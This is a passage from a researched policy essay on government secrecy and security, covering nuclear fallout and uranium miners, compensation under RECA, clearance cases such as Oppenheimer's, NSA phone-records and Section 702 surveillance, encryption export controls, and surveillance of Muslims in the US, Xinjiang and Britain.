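The army tested the first atomic bomb at the Trinity site in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, without warning or evacuating nearby residents. Stafford Warren, the Manhattan Project's chief doctor, measured the fallout and advised five days later that any further test would need a site with nobody living within 150 miles. The army told the press that an ammunition store had exploded. That lie protected a real military secret until the bombing of Hiroshima three weeks after the test, but the need for secrecy does not explain why officials failed to warn families afterwards about the rainwater they collected for drinking.

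In 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) opened a test site about 65 miles from Las Vegas, and by 1962 it had exploded about 100 bombs above ground there. After Eastman Kodak complained that fallout was spoiling photographic film, the AEC agreed to tell film makers in advance where fallout was likely to land. It gave dairy farmers no such forecasts, although cows that ate contaminated grass passed radioactive iodine into their milk, and the iodine collected in the thyroid glands of children who drank it. In a 1957 booklet, the AEC told people near the site that their best action was not to worry about fallout. Forty years later, the National Cancer Institute estimated that the Nevada tests would cause between 10,000 and 75,000 cases of thyroid cancer across the country.

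Officials would have said that they were protecting the tests as well as their own reputations. ACHRE found that they often feared the public would understand the information perfectly well and turn against programmes that policymakers thought essential. Many sincerely believed that the country's survival depended on testing. But voters could not meaningfully accept the danger for the sake of security if officials withheld the facts because they feared voters would refuse.

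Marshall Islanders had even less say, because the United States governed their islands under a United Nations trusteeship and they could not vote in American elections. In the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, a hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Radioactive ash fell on Rongelap, roughly 100 miles away. The navy had moved the people of Rongelap before much smaller tests in 1946, but this time commanders left them there, even though forecasters had reported that the winds were becoming less favourable. After the explosion, the Americans evacuated their own weather-station crew a day before the islanders.

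The AEC announced that the islanders had no burns and were well. Within weeks, many had burns and were losing their hair. Military and AEC doctors treated them and also studied them in a secret project. The doctor in charge was ordered to keep silent and told that one reason was possible adverse public reaction. Part of the secret soon came out because ash had also fallen on a Japanese fishing boat, whose crew returned to port sick.

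In 1957 the AEC let the people of Rongelap go home to an island it knew was still contaminated. Doctors later found thyroid tumours in most of those who had been under ten in 1954. Many islanders believe the Americans exposed them deliberately as an experiment. ACHRE found no evidence for this, but decades of secrecy had given the islanders little reason to trust official denials.

A 1986 agreement provided $150 million for damage from all the nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands and barred further claims in American courts. A tribunal created by the agreement later awarded more than $2 billion, most of which remains unpaid.

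### Uranium miners

The harm to uranium miners is better documented, but secrecy explains less of it. In 1948 the AEC promised to buy all the uranium ore American miners could produce, at a guaranteed price. Several thousand men, many of them Navajo, mined it in Arizona, New Mexico, Utah and Colorado. Doctors had reported in 1879 that about three-quarters of miners in the ore mountains between Germany and the present-day Czech Republic died of lung cancer. The likely cause was radon, a radioactive gas, and ACHRE's *The Uranium Miners* reports that American mines contained more of it than European mines.

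Some scientists had doubted that radon was to blame, because the radiation dose from the gas seemed too small. In 1951 William Bale and John Harley showed that radon decays into solid particles that cling to dust and stay in the lungs, which made the calculated dose 76 times larger. In January of that year, US Public Health Service staff had already told the AEC that radon levels were probably high enough to injure miners and that ventilation would reduce those levels.

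The Public Health Service was also studying the miners. To get into privately owned mines, its researchers had agreed with the owners not to "alarm the miners". They examined the men for years and told them little more than that they were studying "miners' health". The first federal warning that ACHRE could find was a 1959 pamphlet that mentioned lung cancer but not the size of the risk. The federal government set no enforceable limit on radon in the mines until 1967.

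By 1990, 410 of the 4,100 miners in the study had died of lung cancer, when about 75 such deaths would have been expected. The study included 757 nonwhite miners, most of them Navajo, according to NIOSH, the federal workplace safety research institute. Miners' families may also have been at risk. *What The Mines Left Behind* (Wild, 2026) describes a Navajo miner whose young children ran to hug him after work while his clothes were still covered in yellow dust.

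Much of this could have happened in any mining boom. The European miners had died long before anyone thought of an atomic bomb. Duncan Holaday, who directed the Public Health Service study, said researchers had made the same bargain with owners in industrial surveys for decades. The AEC's lawyers held that the commission had no legal power over safety in private mines, and there were few state inspectors. ACHRE found no record of officials citing national security as a reason not to ventilate the mines, and thought it remarkable that so much of the affair had taken place in the open.

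In *Begay v. United States* (1984), a federal judge ruled that the government was immune from a lawsuit brought by uranium miners, though he wrote that their situation "cries for redress". He found that the government had needed an uninterrupted supply of uranium for urgent national security purposes, and that researchers had kept quiet about the risks partly for fear that miners would quit. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) was not convinced that safer mines would have threatened the supply, since ventilation was fairly cheap and better conditions might have attracted workers. However, a Colorado mining official reportedly warned in 1960 that a proposed radon limit would stop work in 98 percent of the mines.

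The need for bombs cannot by itself explain why the miners went unprotected, because the AEC needed beryllium for bombs too, and it protected beryllium workers. Its legal authority over private beryllium plants was also doubtful, but after newspapers reported deaths among workers and neighbours in 1948, its New York office made the plants meet an exposure limit. ACHRE reports that nobody became sick with beryllium disease after the limit took effect. The same office wanted to put health rules into uranium contracts, but headquarters took uranium buying away from it, and several of its staff resigned. Beryllium made people ill quickly and publicly, whereas lung cancer took ten years or more to appear.

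Secrecy made it harder for the miners to get the publicity that had helped the beryllium workers. In 1952 Wilhelm Hueper, a cancer specialist at the National Cancer Institute, planned to tell Colorado doctors about the European deaths. At the AEC's request, his director ordered him to delete the passage, so he did not attend. Hueper said an AEC official then asked for his dismissal. That year the Public Health Service warned of serious danger to health in its first report, but gave the report only to officials and mining companies. The press release said "no evidence of health damage from radioactivity had been found", which was true but meant little, because the cancers had not had time to develop.

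The delay probably harmed miners. In 1959 the AEC began arranging inspections of the mines it owned and leased out, and radon levels there fell sharply within ten months. Secrecy helped keep a known remedy from the miners, though it did not create the hazard.

The historian of technology Gabrielle Hecht found that uranium miners in Africa often lacked protection because mines were not treated as nuclear workplaces. In *Being Nuclear* (2012), she argues that what counts as "nuclear" depends on political decisions by governments and companies as well as on radioactivity. International safeguards from the late 1960s left mines and ore mills off the list of main nuclear facilities. This made some sense for stopping the spread of bombs, because ore needs a great deal of processing before it can be used in a weapon. It also suited companies that wanted to trade uranium like any other metal. But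 mines in countries such as Gabon, Niger and Namibia then came under weaker radiation rules, and many workers had no dose records to prove later that the job had made them ill.

Hecht notes that a 1995 US government report listed no nuclear activities in those three countries. Eight years later, President Bush cited an alleged attempt to buy African uranium as evidence that Iraq was building a bomb. A nuclear label alone would not have protected the miners, as the American case shows, and colonial and racist labour practices endangered African miners whatever they were digging. Still, Hecht's account helps explain how uranium could receive intense attention as a possible weapon but very little as a workplace hazard.

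### Compensation since 1990

Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) in 1990. It pays fixed sums to people who have certain diseases and meet conditions on where they lived or worked, without their having to sue or prove that radiation caused their illness. Miners could receive $100,000, test participants $75,000 and people who lived downwind $50,000.

To claim compensation, miners at first had to document a minimum exposure to radon, but many of the records no longer existed. ACHRE criticised this test as much stricter than those for the other groups, and noted that Navajo families often struggled to obtain the marriage certificates and other papers required. Congress eased the requirements in 2000. Even so, officials rejected 38 percent of miners' claims under the old law, compared with 16 percent of claims from people downwind.

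The act lapsed in June 2024 because the House of Representatives did not vote on a renewal that the Senate had passed. Congress revived and expanded it in July 2025 in a large budget law. People downwind can now receive $100,000, and the law also covers some people who lived, worked or went to school near Manhattan Project waste. *Downwinders*, a web page from National Cancer Benefits, a firm that helps claimants, lists all of New Mexico as eligible, so families near Trinity can claim eighty years after the test. The table uses figures from the Justice Department's *Awards to Date 08/28/2026* (2026).

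| Group | Approved, old law | Denied, old law | Paid, old law | Approved, new law | Pending, new law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People downwind | 27,316 | 5,310 | $1.37 billion | 3,992 | 22,517 |
| Test participants | 5,768 | 4,007 | $422 million | 70 | 114 |
| Uranium workers | 9,515 | 5,163 | $951 million | 323 | 1,205 |
| People near Manhattan Project waste | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | 5,365 | 18,077 |

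By 17 November 2026, the Justice Department (2026) had awarded more than $1 billion under the new law, on top of $2.74 billion under the old one. It had received over 67,000 new claims and approved over 14,000. Claimants have until the end of 2027 to apply, according to *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*, a guide for patients. Miners receive $100,000, as they did in 1990, although prices are now roughly two and a half times as high. The act still excludes Marshall Islanders, because it covers people downwind only of tests within the United States, but American servicemen who took part in the Pacific tests can claim.

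Other costs of the programme continue. In *Uranium waste keeps Navajo families from returning home amid empty cleanup promises*, McCumber counts 523 abandoned uranium sites on or next to the Navajo Nation. The government planned to clean up the highest-priority site by 2011 but has not begun the main work. Workers who became ill while cleaning up the Hanford plutonium plant can file claims under a Washington state law. According to ProPublica's *Nuclear Weapons Waste Made Workers Sick*, the Department of Energy did not recommend approving any of the 102 new claims filed there since 2023. The state approved three-quarters of them, and the department appealed almost every approval.

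### Scientists without clearance

Secrecy also determined who could work in nuclear science. The 1946 Atomic Energy Act required background investigations for people who would see restricted data. The government controlled most of the field, so a nuclear physicist who lost clearance might have to leave it. After the wartime spy cases, officials had good reason to check people for contact with foreign agents, but they also asked about relatives' politics and old friendships, and for decades they treated homosexuality as a security risk.

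Excluding scientists could also help a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties, which he denied. The United States held him for five years and then sent him to China, where he led its missile development.

The best-known case is J. Robert Oppenheimer's. He had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, and in 1949 he advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The AEC suspended his clearance in December 1953, citing that advice and his past communist associations. Officials had known about most of those associations when they cleared him in 1947. At a closed hearing in April and May 1954, his lawyer, who had no clearance, could not see some of the evidence. The FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's phone and passed on what he discussed with his lawyers.

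The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) upheld that result by four votes to one, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway. The government lost an experienced adviser, and other scientists could see what might happen to them if they gave unwelcome advice, though nobody can measure how many kept quiet. Oppenheimer died in 1967, and in December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision because she found that the AEC had broken its own rules.

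## Did mass surveillance and encryption controls make people safer?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, began collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, nearly all of whom it had no reason to suspect. The FBI, by contrast, had tapped J. Robert Oppenheimer's phone because it suspected him. President Bush at first authorised the NSA's collection in secret orders that he renewed every 30 to 45 days. From May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in closed session and normally hears only the government's side, approved it instead.

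The court relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed the FBI to demand business records relevant to an investigation. Congress extended the section twice while the programme was running, but an ordinary reader of the law would not have guessed that it covered everybody's calls. The public found out in June 2013, when the *Guardian* published an article based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

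### Everyone's phone records

The best evidence on the programme's results is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The board is an independent, bipartisan agency with five members, and it could read the classified files.

Phone companies sent the NSA new call records every day. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years. An analyst began with a "seed", a phone number that one of 22 designated officials had reasonable grounds to suspect was linked to terrorism. The software found every number that had been in contact with the seed (the first hop), then the contacts of those numbers (the second) and then their contacts (the third). If each number had 75 new contacts, the first hop would reach 75 numbers, the second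 5,625 and the third about 420,000.

The NSA used about 300 seeds in 2012. Late that year the court let it copy the results of all its searches into a separate database. On the same assumption, that database would cover more than 120 million numbers. Analysts could search it for foreign intelligence without any suspicion about the number they typed in.

Holding all the phone records in advance had advantages. An analyst could see a suspect's contacts almost at once, whereas a demand to a phone company might take days or longer. The NSA's records went back five years, while companies had to keep theirs for only 18 months. Searching the contacts of a suspect's contacts, known as the second hop, could also show that two suspects shared a contact whom nobody had thought to investigate.

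After Snowden's leaks, US intelligence agencies listed 54 counter-terrorism successes that their surveillance had contributed to, 12 of them involving the phone records programme. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined those 12, asking what the records had added and whether a narrower request would have worked as well. The board had "not identified a single instance" in which the programme made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. In one case in seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, but he was not planning an attack and the FBI might have found him anyway. Otherwise, the records mostly duplicated information the FBI already had or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection.

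According to the ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*, three of the five members agreed with these conclusions. One of the two dissenters, Rachel Brand, argued that the programme might not show its full value until the next large plot. The majority partly agreed, because intelligence work is cumulative and a single tool rarely stops an attack alone. But the possibility of a future attack could justify collecting almost anything. The agencies had also chosen the 12 cases themselves, presumably as their strongest examples.

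New America, a think tank in Washington, reached a similar result in January 2014 from public records. It looked at how the investigations of 225 people began. The United States had charged them all with terrorism since September 2001, and all had links to al-Qaeda or shared its ideology. The phone records had an identifiable role in starting at most 1.8 percent of the cases. Informants and tips from families and neighbours each started far more. Public records did not show how 62 of the cases began, and some of those may have started with secret surveillance.

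Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015. Under the replacement system, phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those within two hops of a suspect, meaning the suspect's contacts and their contacts. The NSA stopped using this system in 2019 after repeatedly receiving records it had no right to hold. The system had cost about $100 million and given the FBI two leads it did not already have.

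### When almost everyone is innocent

Critics of mass surveillance often point to the base-rate problem. When the target is very rare, even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms.

Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 300 million are plotting an attack. A computer searches everyone's records for suspicious patterns, catches 99 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. It flags 990 plotters and about 300,000 innocent people, so the chance that a flagged person is a plotter is

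990 / (990 + 299,999) ≈ 0.0033

or about 1 in 300. The FBI has roughly 13,000 special agents. If one agent needed a week to check each name, the list would keep all of them busy for more than five months. For even half of the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag only about three innocent people in a million.

The assumed accuracy is also optimistic. A bank can train its fraud software on millions of stolen cards, but terrorist plots have been too few and too varied for anyone to know what pattern to look for.

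Defenders of screening can reply that a flagged person is still about a thousand times more likely to be a plotter than someone chosen at random, so screening could be a useful first step. A second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, would leave about 980 plotters and 300 innocent people. In practice the two tests would probably make many of the same mistakes, because unusual travel and payments that trigger one program would trigger the other. Screening is also useful as a first step only if the follow-up takes few resources and does little harm to the 300,000 innocent people flagged.

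The result is very different when investigators test only people they already have good reason to suspect. The second column below applies the same test to 1,000 suspects, of whom 100 are plotters.

| | Whole population | People already under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 300 million | 1,000 |
| Plotters among them | 1,000 | 100 |
| Plotters flagged | 990 | 99 |
| Innocent people flagged | About 300,000 | About 1 |
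| Flags that are right | About 1 in 300 | About 99 in 100 |

The base-rate argument therefore applies to programmes that search everybody's data for suspicious patterns, but not to a wiretap on a known suspect. Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research project that Congress stopped funding in 2003, was meant to lead to such a programme.

The problem of false positives applies only partly to the phone records. The NSA said that it did not search them for patterns and that every search began with a particular number. The problem does appear at the third hop from that number, where even if ten of the 420,000 numbers belonged to accomplices, an analyst would find only one accomplice for every 42,000 numbers. But the board mainly objected that the FBI could get the useful records, those close to a suspect, in other ways.

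### Foreign targets under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, let the agencies read what people wrote and said as well as whom they contacted. Its targets had to be foreigners outside the United States. The court approved the agencies' general procedures once a year. The agencies then chose the targets and ordered American phone and internet companies to hand over the targets' communications. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to an official estimate in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

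The board that had found so little value in the phone records viewed the Section 702 programme much more favourably. According to E Pluribus Unum's *PCLOB issues report on U.S. government surveillance under Section 702 of FISA*, the board's July 2014 report found little legally wrong with the programme and considered it a strong tool against terrorism. The board counted about 30 cases in which Section 702 had first revealed an unknown plot or plotter. In September 2009, for example, the NSA was monitoring an email address used by an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan when it saw a message asking for help with explosives. The FBI traced the message to Najibullah Zazi in Colorado, who was preparing to bomb the New York subway.

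The same board judged both programmes within six months and with the same access to secret files, so the contrast is better evidence than two separate studies would be. It is also consistent with the arithmetic, since in most of the successful cases the agencies had started with one person they had reason to suspect. However, the Zazi case does not prove that the agencies needed Section 702. British investigators had reportedly already linked the email address to al-Qaeda, so a judge's order for that one address might have been enough.

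By the board's second report, in September 2023, the debate had shifted to how agencies used messages after collecting them. When a foreign target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can later search the stored messages for an American's name without a warrant. All five members thought Section 702 was valuable and wanted Congress to renew it, but three found little evidence that the FBI's searches for Americans had been very useful and wanted a judge to approve them.

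Supporters of the searches reply that the FBI needs no warrant to read something the government already lawfully holds. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the messages to tax returns, which the FBI can get from the tax authority when it investigates fraud. A federal judge rejected that view in February 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* says her court was the first to require a warrant for such searches. The case is on appeal.

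In April 2024 the House of Representatives split 212 to 212 on a warrant requirement, so the proposal failed. Congress instead wrote the FBI's internal approval rules into law, extended Section 702 for two years, and widened the range of companies that had to help. The FBI reported that its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, warned in January testimony that the true number might be much higher because the FBI had not tracked all its searches.

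The FBI cut these searches by 94 percent, if the figures are roughly right, and nobody has publicly traced an attack to the cut. That suggests most of the searches were unnecessary, though the FBI may have kept the useful ones.

The 2026 renewal of Section 702 failed mainly for other reasons. In April the House voted 235 to 191 to extend the law for three years, but in June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The House then rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, and the law lapsed on 12 June. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that Democrats would not support renewal while Bill Pulte, a housing official, was acting director of national intelligence. President Trump has since tied renewal to an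 elections bill.

The lapse has not yet shown how the country would manage without Section 702, because the collection never stopped. The court had approved another year of collection in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the law lets such orders run until they expire. Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in July, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the volume of foreign communications collected. He worried that companies might stop cooperating.

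A better test may come after 17 March 2027. Unless Congress acts or the court issues a new order, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or works for one. They could hardly do that for 350,000 people. In November they warned Congress that delay would put lives at risk, and the government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. Although that figure indicates how much officials use the material, it doesn't measure how much they would lose if they had fewer targets and needed a judge to approve each one.

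Members of Congress have had to weigh these claims without the court's March ruling. According to press reports, the judge found that FBI search filters had let analysts access Americans' messages without the approvals and records that the 2024 law requires. The government had until 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary, and in late October two senators complained that it had released neither. In mid-November, negotiators had still not decided whether to add the renewal to the annual defence bill, where it would probably pass without a separate vote on warrants.

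### Limits on strong encryption

The NSA collects more when people protect their messages badly. Encryption scrambles a message so only someone with the right key can read it, and before the 1970s hardly anyone outside governments used it. Academics then invented public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers set up a secure connection without first meeting to exchange a secret key. Banks and online shops later depended on it.

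Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, describes how the NSA tried to stop the National Science Foundation from funding cryptography research and warned an engineering society that a conference on the subject would break arms export rules. The press accused the agency of harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the NSA changed course and began talking publicly with universities, which led to an agreement on a limited security review of research. Vermeer thinks the controls worked at first because of that agreement, and that support for them collapsed when officials stopped consulting people outside government.

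For the next two decades, US law classed encryption products as munitions. For much of the 1990s, companies could freely export software with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so the 128-bit keys in some American products were about 300 million billion billion times harder to find by trying every value. In 1995 a French researcher using about 120 computers found a 40-bit key in eight days. An intelligence agency could presumably do it much faster.

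In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip. The NSA had designed it to encrypt phone calls strongly while letting the government decrypt them. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption and disable the government's access. Few people bought the phones anyway, and foreign customers had reason to avoid phones that the US government could tap. The administration had dropped the plan by 1996.

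That year a committee of the National Research Council concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. Most of its 16 members had received classified briefings, and they said the public could debate the question properly without the secret material. This matters because officials defending emergency powers often say critics would agree if they could see the classified evidence. Companies, courts and Congress also pressed for change, and in January 2000 the government allowed firms to export most consumer products with keys of any length after a technical review.

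It is hard to say how much the limits on encryption improved safety. Vermeer judges that they very likely slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad, but that determined users could still get it. PGP, a free American program for encrypting email, had reached other countries within months of its release in 1991. The NSA therefore probably kept reading the messages of foreigners who were careless about security. Some of these people may well have been dangerous, because criminals and even spies can be careless, but most of the files that would show this are closed.

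More is known about the drawbacks of encryption controls. Vermeer reports some evidence that American software firms lost customers to foreign rivals. The controls also slowed the use of encryption inside the United States, where the law had never restricted it. This was partly because many firms did not want to make and support two versions of a product.

Some of the weakness outlasted the rules because programmers had built the export-strength ciphers into the software that protects websites, and many systems still accepted them long after 2000. In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK in March and Logjam in May. In both, an attacker who controlled part of a connection could make a browser and a website use the old weak encryption, then break it and read the traffic. At least a quarter of encrypted websites, including the NSA's, were vulnerable to FREAK when the researchers first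 measured it.

Software companies fixed the flaws quickly, and no large attack using either has come to light, so the known harm is small. But for about fifteen years after the limits ended, the flaws left Americans' banking and email less secure than people thought. Vermeer links the same practice to flaws that researchers revealed in 2023 in a radio standard used by police and emergency services in many countries.

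### The case for police access

Police and intelligence agencies have long asked for a way into encrypted messages. They argue that a judge can authorise a search of a house, a safe or a bank account, so a warrant should cover a phone too. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, so a company cannot hand over messages even if it wants to. It also cannot check them for known images of child abuse, which is how many abuse investigations begin. James Comey, then director of the FBI, warned in 2014 that his agents were "going dark".

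The FBI damaged its case by overstating the problem. It said repeatedly that it had been unable to open almost 7,800 phones in 2017. It admitted in 2018 that it had counted wrongly, and the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Some of those phones could still have come from unsolved murder and kidnapping investigations.

Most computer security specialists say they cannot build a way in that only the police can use. The phone network offers a partial test, because a 1994 law requires American phone companies to build their networks so that police can carry out wiretaps. In 2024 investigators found that hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several of these companies. US officials link the hackers to the Chinese government, which denies involvement. That November the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records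 and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information that police had requested under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

In a joint warning in August 2025, American and allied agencies traced the group's break-ins mainly to known flaws in routers and other network equipment, which the companies could have fixed. The intrusions therefore do not prove that the wiretap systems let the hackers in, but those systems gave intruders something valuable to steal once they were inside. In December 2024, CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, a technology the FBI had criticised for a decade.

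Police can also hack suspects' devices, which does not require weakening encryption for everyone. In 2020 French and Dutch police hacked EncroChat, a company that sold expensive encrypted phones to about 60,000 people. They believed that most of the customers were criminals, so reading the whole network's messages did not overwhelm them with false alarms. By June 2023 the operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests worldwide, and police had learned of planned murders from the messages. Police also read the messages of customers they never charged, and defence lawyers in several countries have challenged the evidence because France kept the hacking method secret.

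## Who was watched, and what did it do to them?

The NSA's phone records covered nearly everyone in the United States. Other programmes after September 2001 selected people by nationality, language or religion, so a small part of the population suffered most of the harm.

### Registering men from 25 countries

On 11 September 2002 the US Justice Department launched the National Security Entry-Exit Registration System (NSEERS). At the border, officials photographed, fingerprinted and questioned certain visitors under oath. From November they also ordered men and boys aged 16 and over who were already in the country on temporary visas to report to an immigration office. The order eventually covered 25 nationalities, and the Congressional Research Service notes that all the countries except North Korea have been described as predominantly Muslim. US citizens, green card holders and refugees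 were exempt. Anyone else who deliberately failed to register could be deported.

By the end of September 2003, 83,519 men had registered inside the country and 93,741 people at the border, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Changes to National Security Entry/Exit Registration System (NSEERS)* (2003). Officials detained 2,870 people, at least briefly. They began deportation proceedings against 13,799 of the men who had registered inside the country, about one in six. Most had overstayed a visa, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to End Immigrant Registration Program* reports, and those arrested in Los Angeles included Iranian exiles, a community with many opponents of Iran's government. Gotham Gazette found blocks in parts of New York where one shop after another had closed.

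The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) said 11 registrants had a connection to terrorism. Staff of the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, reviewed those cases in *Crisis Management and Response Post-September 11*. Border officers had turned two people away because their names were already on a watch list, and a third was still at large. The staff could not tell whether registration had led to an arrest in the other eight cases. James Ziglar, who headed the immigration service when NSEERS began, said that to his knowledge "not one actual terrorist was identified", according to Newsday's *Homeland Security's ill-conceived roundup*.

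No terrorism conviction is known to have resulted from the registration programme, as *More than 50 House Democrats Call on Obama Administration to Completely Dismantle* (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2016) noted. A review of the terrorism convictions in a 2006 Justice Department paper, described in the notes to a Los Angeles Times (2007) article, found that none of the defendants had been subject to registration. The programme would therefore have missed them even if every man required to register had done so.

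Officials also claimed NSEERS deterred attackers, which is harder to check. The Commission staff took the claim seriously, because the hijackers had broken immigration rules and ordinary enforcement might have disrupted their plot. A senior al-Qaeda prisoner said closer checks on Muslims' immigration files and more deportations had made operations harder. But the examples he gave were visa refusals abroad, which did not depend on registering men already in the country.

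The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dropped automatic re-registration in December 2003 and took all 25 countries off the list in 2011. It did not repeal the underlying rules until December 2016, shortly before a new administration took office. In *Removal of Regulations Relating to Special Registration Process for Certain Nonimmigrants* (2016), DHS called the programme obsolete and said that using it again would be counterproductive. By then, officers were fingerprinting and photographing nearly all temporary visitors, whatever their nationality, which was fairer to the 25 nationalities but meant collecting data on far more people.

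### The Demographics Unit in New York

Men who registered under NSEERS knew the government was watching them, but the New York Police Department (NYPD) kept its Demographics Unit secret and denied it existed when the Associated Press revealed it in 2011. Plainclothes officers listened to conversations in cafés and shops and recorded where Muslims ate, worked and prayed. As part of a wider spying programme built with help from the CIA, the NYPD also put informants in mosques and infiltrated Muslim student groups.

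In June 2012 Thomas Galati, who commanded the department's Intelligence Division, testified under oath about the unit's results. According to CBS News' *NYPD*, he said he had never made a lead from what officers overheard since he arrived in 2006, and he knew of none before that. A former senior analyst had credited the unit with the tip behind a conviction for plotting to bomb a subway station, but Galati could find no evidence for this. Urdu has tens of millions of speakers, but Galati said police could record two men complaining about airport security because they spoke Urdu, which he took as a sign of the kind of place where a terrorist might feel comfortable.

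Galati still called the unit an important tool. Police hoped that if they got a tip about, for example, an Afghan terrorist, their maps would show where he was likely to rent a room. The lack of leads does not refute that argument, but the benefit was hypothetical, whereas the surveillance actually affected residents. For *Mapping Muslims* (2013), Diala Shamas and Nermeen Arastu interviewed 57 American Muslims, who described avoiding political talk, suspecting newcomers at the mosque and warning their children away from Muslim student groups. Civil rights organisations published the report and did not choose the interviewees at random, so it shows what kinds of harm occurred but not how common they were.

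The NYPD disbanded the unit in April 2014. JURIST's *Settlement approved in NYPD Muslim surveillance case* (2017) recounts that in February that year, a federal judge ruled that police surveillance of Muslims in New Jersey was lawful. He reasoned that any harm came from the Associated Press, which had published the secret documents. That reasoning would leave people unable to challenge secret surveillance before it was exposed or to hold the police responsible afterwards. An appeal court revived the case in 2015.

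The New York lawsuits produced the more detailed settlement. In *Ruling and Order on Proposed Revised Settlement Agreement*, Judge Haight (2017) approved it after refusing an earlier version that gave the civilian representative too little power. This representative, a lawyer who has never worked for the police, attends the monthly meetings at which commanders open, extend or close investigations. If the lawyer tells the police commissioner that an investigation breaks the rules, the commissioner has seven days to report back. The post lasts at least five years, after which the mayor can abolish it only with the court's agreement.

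In the New Jersey settlement of April 2018, the New York police agreed not to conduct surveillance based on religion or ethnicity. The Christian Science Monitor's *NYPD settles case on illegal surveillance of Muslims* reports that the city paid $75,000 in damages and nearly $1 million in legal fees. One plaintiff, an Army reserve sergeant whose mosques the police had monitored, was due $5,000, according to WNYC's *NYPD Pays $1 Million, Vows Surveillance Reforms After Settling with Muslims*.

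### Xinjiang's policing platform

Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, in north-west China, had no comparable way to challenge the police. Outsiders know about the surveillance there mostly from leaked files, software and people who have left.

Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that police use with the region's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, and had a German security company reverse-engineer the app. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes how the platform combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. When the platform flags somebody, it sends an officer an instruction to investigate, and the officer enters the results into the app, down to the colour of the person's car. Grounds for suspicion included using unusual amounts of electricity, often avoiding the front door, having WhatsApp and donating enthusiastically to a mosque.

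A flag could lead to detention without trial. According to a police bulletin published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two-thirds, to "education and training" centres and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that police in the regional capital, Ürümqi, had searched 1.2 million phones over nine months for files on a list of supposedly violent or terrorist material. They found matches on about 1,400 phones, roughly one in 850. More than half of the matching files appeared to be ordinary religious material, such as readings from the Quran. The police's list treated common religious practice as a sign of terrorism, so many of the matches were false alarms.

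The UN human rights office published its assessment in August 2022, based on official documents, satellite images and interviews with 40 people who had lived in the region. It found credible allegations of torture and sexual violence, and concluded that large-scale arbitrary detention "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". It could not confirm how many people the authorities had held.

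China rejects the assessment, saying that the centres gave vocational training, that everyone had left them by the end of 2019, and that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attack since the end of 2016. The earlier danger was real. Attackers killed 31 people at Kunming railway station in March 2014 and dozens at an Ürümqi market two months later. After attacks that frequent, several years without one are unlikely to be due to luck alone. But outsiders cannot check the official record, and imprisoning a large share of a region's young men would reduce almost any kind of violence. Any measure of safety also has to count the people harmed in detention.

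### Britain's Prevent duty

Since 2015, schools, hospitals, councils and other public bodies in Britain have had a legal duty to help stop people being drawn into terrorism. Their staff, including teachers and doctors, are asked to look for warning signs and can refer anyone who worries them to a programme called Prevent. The Home Office counted 6,922 referrals in the year to March 2024. Of these, 512 led to support through Channel, which offers mentoring and other help.

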